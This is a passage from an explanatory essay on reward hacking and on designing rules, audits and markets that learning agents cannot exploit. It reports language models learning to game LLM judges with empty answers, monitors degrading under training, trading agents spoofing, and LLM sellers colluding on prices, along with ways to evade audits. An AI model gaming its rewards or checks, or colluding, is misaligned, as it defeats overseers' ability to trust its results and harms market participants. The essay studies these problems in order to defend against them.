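where γ sets how severe the adjustment is. With γ = 1, an answer with a reward of 10 and a 20% chance of being genuine earns 2. Llama-3.1-8B exploited a programming task in 3.8% of cases before reinforcement learning and 56.9% after ordinary training, but 18.4% after training with the adjusted reward. The detector also helped against kinds of exploit it had not trained on. Still, the model cheated nearly five times as often as it had at the start.

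Developers may keep one monitor out of training so they can rely on it later. Preliminary experiments in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* suggest this does not always work. Training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception detector less reliable, and training against the deception detector sometimes did the same to the monitor.

### Predicting which loophole training will find

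Developers could avoid much of this work if they knew in advance which exploit an agent would learn. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a simple way to predict this. They trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

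Before training, the researchers measured how often the small model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted each one. They then calculated

exposure = 256 × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of these the judge accepts)

where 256 is the number of answers the model gives in each training step. For example, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.1 rewarded answers per step. A pattern that gets past the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers has an exposure of about 0.7. Training should reinforce the more common pattern first, even though the rarer one is better at fooling the judge.

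The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the model had produced most often before training in only two. The researchers also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, as a developer might after discovering an exploit, and correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them.

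The model exploited the judge only when the problems were hard. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. If the judge accepts an exploit on a hard problem, that answer may be the only one of the eight to earn a reward, so it gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as it would on an easy problem. This may also help explain why "silver" took over sooner in the Prime Intellect runs when the stated task was stricter.

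The predictions worked under rather artificial conditions. The small model had originally produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them to its earlier training data. Without this addition, the model did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later became dominant.

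Developers could use the same calculation for hand-written components. In the scheduler example, an agent that chooses at random leaves early half the time, which always preserves its priority, so the exploit has a high exposure. But developers can only calculate the exposure of exploits somebody has thought of. The method would probably also work less well for a model that can read a component's code and devise an exploit it has never produced before.

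### Looking for manipulation in markets

Stock exchanges monitored traders for manipulation long before learned agents became a concern. Their surveillance software searches records of orders, cancellations and trades for suspicious sequences. One sign of spoofing is a small sale followed within moments by the cancellation of much larger buy orders. The software also looks for people who trade with themselves, push the price up just before the market closes, or flood the exchange with orders to slow down competitors (quote stuffing). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggested that an agent rewarded for trading profits might learn spoofing or quote stuffing, and Byrd's simulated agent did learn to spoof.

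Comparing a trader's orders on the two sides of the market reveals more about spoofing than the trader's cancellation rate does. A high cancellation rate is not enough to identify a spoofer, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices change. A US jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015. About 36% of his small orders on one exchange led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

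American law defines spoofing by intent, so prosecutors have to show that the trader meant to cancel an order when placing it. They can look for evidence in messages, testimony and the instructions in a trading program. The programmer who wrote Coscia's software, for example, testified about what Coscia had asked for. With a learned trader, there may be no such evidence, because the company asked only for profit and the agent's habit of cancelling orders exists only as numbers in a neural network. A ban based on a trade's effects, like the Norwegian one, avoids this problem, but it can also cover people who distort a price by accident.

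A swap test might help investigators. They could run the agent in a simulated market where the other traders ignore orders that have not yet led to a trade. If the cancelled orders earn the agent money only when other traders react to them, that would be good evidence that they work by misleading people. The simulated traders would have to be realistic. The test would not show what anyone at the company intended, so investigators would still need to find out whether staff knew about the orders, for example from an exchange's warning, and let the agent keep trading.

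## Can rules be made harder to exploit?

Catching a trader who spoofs doesn't change the rules that made spoofing profitable. Designers can instead choose rules by considering how agents will respond to them. A rule that stays fixed while an agent trains works like a public promise about what the component will do, and the agent adapts to it. A rule that works well with today's users may therefore work badly later, as the German reactive power market did once an agent learned to create demand.

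Game theorists call this a Stackelberg problem, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses a best response. Here the designer leads and the agent follows. If x is a rule, b(x) is the agent's best response to it and H is the resulting harm, the designer should look for the x that minimises

H(x, b(x))

and should not assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did under the old rule.

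### Inspections the agent cannot predict

Suppose an agent runs a factory five days a week. Dumping waste illegally saves the factory €1,000 a day and does €3,000 of damage. An inspector who arrives that day limits the damage to €1,000 and imposes a fine that leaves the factory €2,000 worse off. Each visit costs the public €200. Leaving the fine out of the public's side, the daily payoffs are:

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
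|---|---|---|
| Factory dumps waste | factory −€2,000, public −€1,200 | factory +€1,000, public −€3,000 |
| Factory obeys the law | factory €0, public −€200 | factory €0, public €0 |

If the inspector always comes on Monday and Wednesday, the agent learns to dump on the other three days. The factory gains €3,000 a week and the public loses €9,400. Now suppose a computer decides each morning whether to send the inspector, with a probability of 0.4. The average is still two visits a week, but dumping now earns

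0.6 × €1,000 − 0.4 × €2,000 = −€200 a day

The agent's best response is to obey, and the public loses only the €400 that the visits cost. Any probability of a visit above one third is enough to make obeying the best response, whereas a fixed schedule would need a visit every day.

The computer has to make a separate draw each day. If it picked two days at random each week, a factory that had visits on Monday and Tuesday could safely dump until the weekend. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits and notes that committing to the right strategy keeps the other side honest only while visits remain.

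It also matters that the inspector cannot back out. If the factory always obeyed, each visit would waste €200, so an inspector free to choose would stop coming, and the factory would start dumping again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that, without commitment, the only stable outcome in such a game has some inspection and some lawbreaking. A program can keep inspecting with probability 0.4 even after years of clean visits. The probability can therefore be fixed and public, as long as the daily draw stays secret.

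In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that files 12 reports, of which an auditor checks four. A company that knew the dates of the checks overstated its results by five percentage points in the other eight reports, and the auditor never caught it. Drawing the dates at random made no difference if the auditor then published them. If the dates stayed secret and the company always overstated its results, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average.

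People and companies respond to real schedules in much the same way. Some American air-quality monitors have run only one day in six, and *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other days. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) found that police checkpoints in India cut night-time road deaths by 25% when they rotated among three places, but had no significant effect when they stayed in one place. Even unannounced visits can be predictable. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi) reports that American nursing homes slacken after an inspection and work harder as the next one approaches.

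More inspections do not always help. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September while it breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) varied the timing of government inspections at street markets and sent mystery shoppers to ask for hake. Unpredictable inspections made a stall 19 percentage points less likely to sell it. Predictable ones made a stall 6 points less likely to, a difference that could be due to chance. Vendors learned to hide the fish in coolers or claim it had been frozen since August. Frequent inspections had a smaller effect than infrequent ones, perhaps because they gave vendors more practice at evading them, although that difference could also be due to chance.

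Random timing is unnecessary if violations leave lasting evidence. If an inspector who visited a factory every Friday could find traces of the whole week's dumping, and fined the factory for each day of it, the fixed visit would deter dumping on all five days.

### Rules that reward honesty

A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to lie, because telling the truth is each participant's best response whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The table shows the gain to a bidder who values an item at €30:

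| Highest rival bid | Bids €20 | Bids €30 (honest) | Bids €40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | €15 | €15 | €15 |
| €25 | €0 | €5 | €5 |
| €35 | €0 | €0 | −€5 |

An honest bid is never worse than any other, because a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay if they win. Similarly, a job does best under the corrected scheduler by using its full slice.

An agent may still fail to find the honest strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had older language models bid for items worth up to $49. On average, GPT-4o bid $3.30 too little and Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 too little. The researchers then kept the payment rule but raised the price step by step, asking each model only whether to stay in. The average errors shrank to $0.50 and $0.30. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that the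 reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value in sealed auctions, without a rising price.

The guarantee covers one bidder in one auction with nothing else at stake. Suppose the bidder who values the item at €30 also owns ten contracts that each pay out the auction price. If a rival bids €35, an honest bid of €30 sets the price at €30, while a bid of €34 raises it to €34 and earns the bidder another €40 on the contracts. Power producers who practise inc-dec gaming similarly profit from the link between two markets.

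Repeated auctions give agents another way to exploit the rule. If two agents both value an item at €30 and bid honestly, the winner pays €30 and gains nothing. If they take turns, with one bidding €30 and the other €0, the winner pays nothing and gains €30, so each agent averages €15 per auction. The payment rule that makes honest bidding safe in a single auction also makes this kind of collusion stable, because the agent whose turn it is to lose would have to pay at least €30 to win and so has no reason to break the arrangement.

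Simple learners do not necessarily discover how to keep bids low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, with two Q-learning bidders and an item worth 1. The bidders learned to compete in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, they settled at an average bid of 0.24. Telling both bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions competitive too. However, these bidders did not remember who had won the previous auction, so they would have struggled to learn to take turns winning.

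More capable agents can sustain high prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model sellers settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level in all ten runs. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) reports that learning bidders sometimes kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Changing who competes with whom may help keep prices down, since *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) links higher prices to lasting partnerships.

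### Repairing rules and searching for flaws

Designers often repair a rule only after somebody has exploited it. By then they know the flaw is real, but the harm has already happened, and they miss any exploit that nobody has noticed. A repair can also be too narrow. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Office of Inspector General, found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when monitors that run one day in three were off. It was about 4% higher when daily monitors were off, so the published timetable cannot explain everything, and the report found no evidence of deliberate manipulation at any particular site. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the timetable and to screen the data for suspicious gaps. But anyone who watches a monitor for a few weeks can still predict when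 it will run if it keeps running every third day.

Before releasing a rule, designers can instead train an agent to exploit it, rewarding the agent for the harm it causes or the profit it makes. The agents that attacked congestion controllers and a traffic signal show that such searches can succeed. A search can still miss flaws that the simulator leaves out, or harms that the reward does not count. It can also fail by chance. If each training run has a 20% chance of finding an exploit, ten independent runs will all miss it about 11% of the time. A different learning algorithm may help more than extra runs, since one of the two that researchers tried in the German electricity market found no exploit.

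Designers could estimate how many flaws their search misses by planting known flaws in a copy of the rule and counting how many the search finds. They also need to repair the rule when an agent exploits a flaw they missed, and can keep each old exploit as a test for later versions.

Hand-written tests are a faster option, but they cover only the strategies that somebody thought of. Burnat and Davidson's benchmark runs five ways of gaming an audit in under a minute. In one of them, the company bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The auditor's margin of error grows from 3.1 to 9.8 percentage points, so a five-point overstatement passes even if the auditor checks it. Requiring at least 500 cases exposes the trick at the first audit.

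Shah and colleagues suggest using language models to screen auction designs before testing them on people. Their simulations included more than 1,000 auctions and cost less than $400 with GPT-4o. Results from three older models mostly ranked the auction formats in the same order of difficulty as people's results, but they did not reliably predict the size and direction of people's mistakes. GPT-5-mini made too few mistakes in private-value auctions to rank those formats by difficulty. A test agent that plays well therefore may not reveal how others will misplay a rule, and tests with a bidder that sees one auction at a time cannot reveal collusion across many.

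### Should the component learn too?

A component that adapts is harder to memorise, because a trick that works against it may stop working. But an agent that understands how the component adapts can steer it, taking over the role of leader and making the component the follower.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied how well a patient opponent can do against a learner of this kind. A no-regret learner does almost as well over many rounds as it would have done by always playing its best single action. Many such learners mostly choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. This simplified version of the paper's example gives the agent's payoff first and the component's second:

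| | Component plays Left | Component plays Middle | Component plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the agent had to commit to one fixed mix of Top and Bottom, it could earn at most 0 per round. This is its Stackelberg value. It can earn more by changing its behaviour halfway through 1,000 rounds:

1. The agent plays Top for 500 rounds. The component settles on Left, whose total reaches 50. Right's total stays at 0 and Middle's falls to −500.
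2. The agent switches to Bottom. Left's total drops to 0 after 50 rounds, and the component moves to Right.
3. Middle would now be the component's best reply, but its total needs another 450 rounds to recover. In each of those rounds the agent earns 2.

The agent earns about 900 in total, or 0.9 per round, and the average approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks. The component still meets its guarantee, because it earns about 0 in total, the same as it would have earned by always playing Middle or always playing Right. So a component can pass a standard test of good learning while an opponent steers its choices.

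No-swap-regret learning prevents this with a stronger guarantee. It also compares each of the learner's actions with the alternatives over the rounds in which the learner played that action. In the example, the component would have earned 450 by playing Middle in the rounds when it played Right. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that an opponent of a no-swap-regret learner cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The same limit applies to an opponent of a no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

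Under mild conditions, though, the opponent can get very close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, so even the stronger guarantee leaves the agent with the advantage of a leader. (*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that this can fail when the opponent faces two learners. See *Playing against no-regret players* for the counterexample.)

To steer a component that learns, an agent needs patience and knowledge of how the component learns, and it may lack either. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, would give up almost nothing now for a reward 500 rounds away. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that computing the best plan against a given learner can also be intractable. But an agent may not need the best plan. The paper describes an earlier result that a seller can take almost the entire value of a trade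 from a buyer who learns by favoring the options with the highest total past payoffs.

Rules that react to evidence have a similar weakness even if they do not learn. One of Burnat and Davidson's auditors first checks the reports on two known dates, then checks every later report once it sees a large discrepancy. A company that was honest on those two dates never triggered the extra checks and could overstate the other ten reports, compared with only eight under the plain schedule of four audits.

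### Training against many components

Developers can also vary the components an agent trains with, so a trick that works on only one of them earns less reward on average. This helped in air hockey, where an agent trained against many opponents easily beat one trained against a single baseline.

Variety does much less if a failed trick costs almost nothing. In the scheduler example, leaving early gains 35 under the old rule and loses 0.55 under the corrected one. If a share p of training uses the old rule, and the agent has to choose one policy for both, leaving early pays on average when

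35p > 0.55(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 1.5%. Ninety-seven corrected schedulers and three faulty ones would still teach the exploit. If leaving early lost 10 under the corrected rule, the threshold would be about 22%.

An agent that can tell its components apart may instead learn a separate exploit for each, as the rock-paper-scissors agents did with many of their opponents. Varied training is therefore better at preventing accidental dependence than at removing a profitable exploit. An exchange operator also cannot control how its customers train their agents, so it cannot rely on varied training to protect its rules.

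### What designers give up

Fixed rules are convenient. A technician has to visit some of the EPA's monitors to collect each sample, and a regular timetable saves the states money. With the factory's random inspections, about one week in 13 would have no visit, and about one in 100 would have five. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) warns that it is hard to schedule staff for random times without a lot of idle time. It also recommends automating the random choice, because guards who choose for themselves would not choose randomly.

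Random inspections give every factory the same chance of a visit, but some can still be inspected more often than others. With 260 working days and a daily probability of 0.4, the spread would be fairly even, with most factories getting between 88 and 120 visits a year. If the expected number were only one visit a year, more than a third of factories would get none. Minimum sample sizes can be unfair in a different way, since Burnat and Davidson's 500-case rule would also flag an honest company that has only 300 cases to report. An adaptive rule may treat two people in identical circumstances differently because it changed between their applications.

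Auditors can check a fixed rule by running it again on the same inputs. They can also check random inspections if the inspectorate publishes the probability beforehand and the draws afterwards. An adaptive component is harder to check because auditors need the version that made each decision and the data that shaped that version, which may include an agent's attempts to steer it. The price in a second-price auction is easy to recalculate from the bids, but bidders have to trust that the second-highest bid was real. A dishonest seller who knows the winner bid €30 could invent a rival bid of €29 to raise the price.
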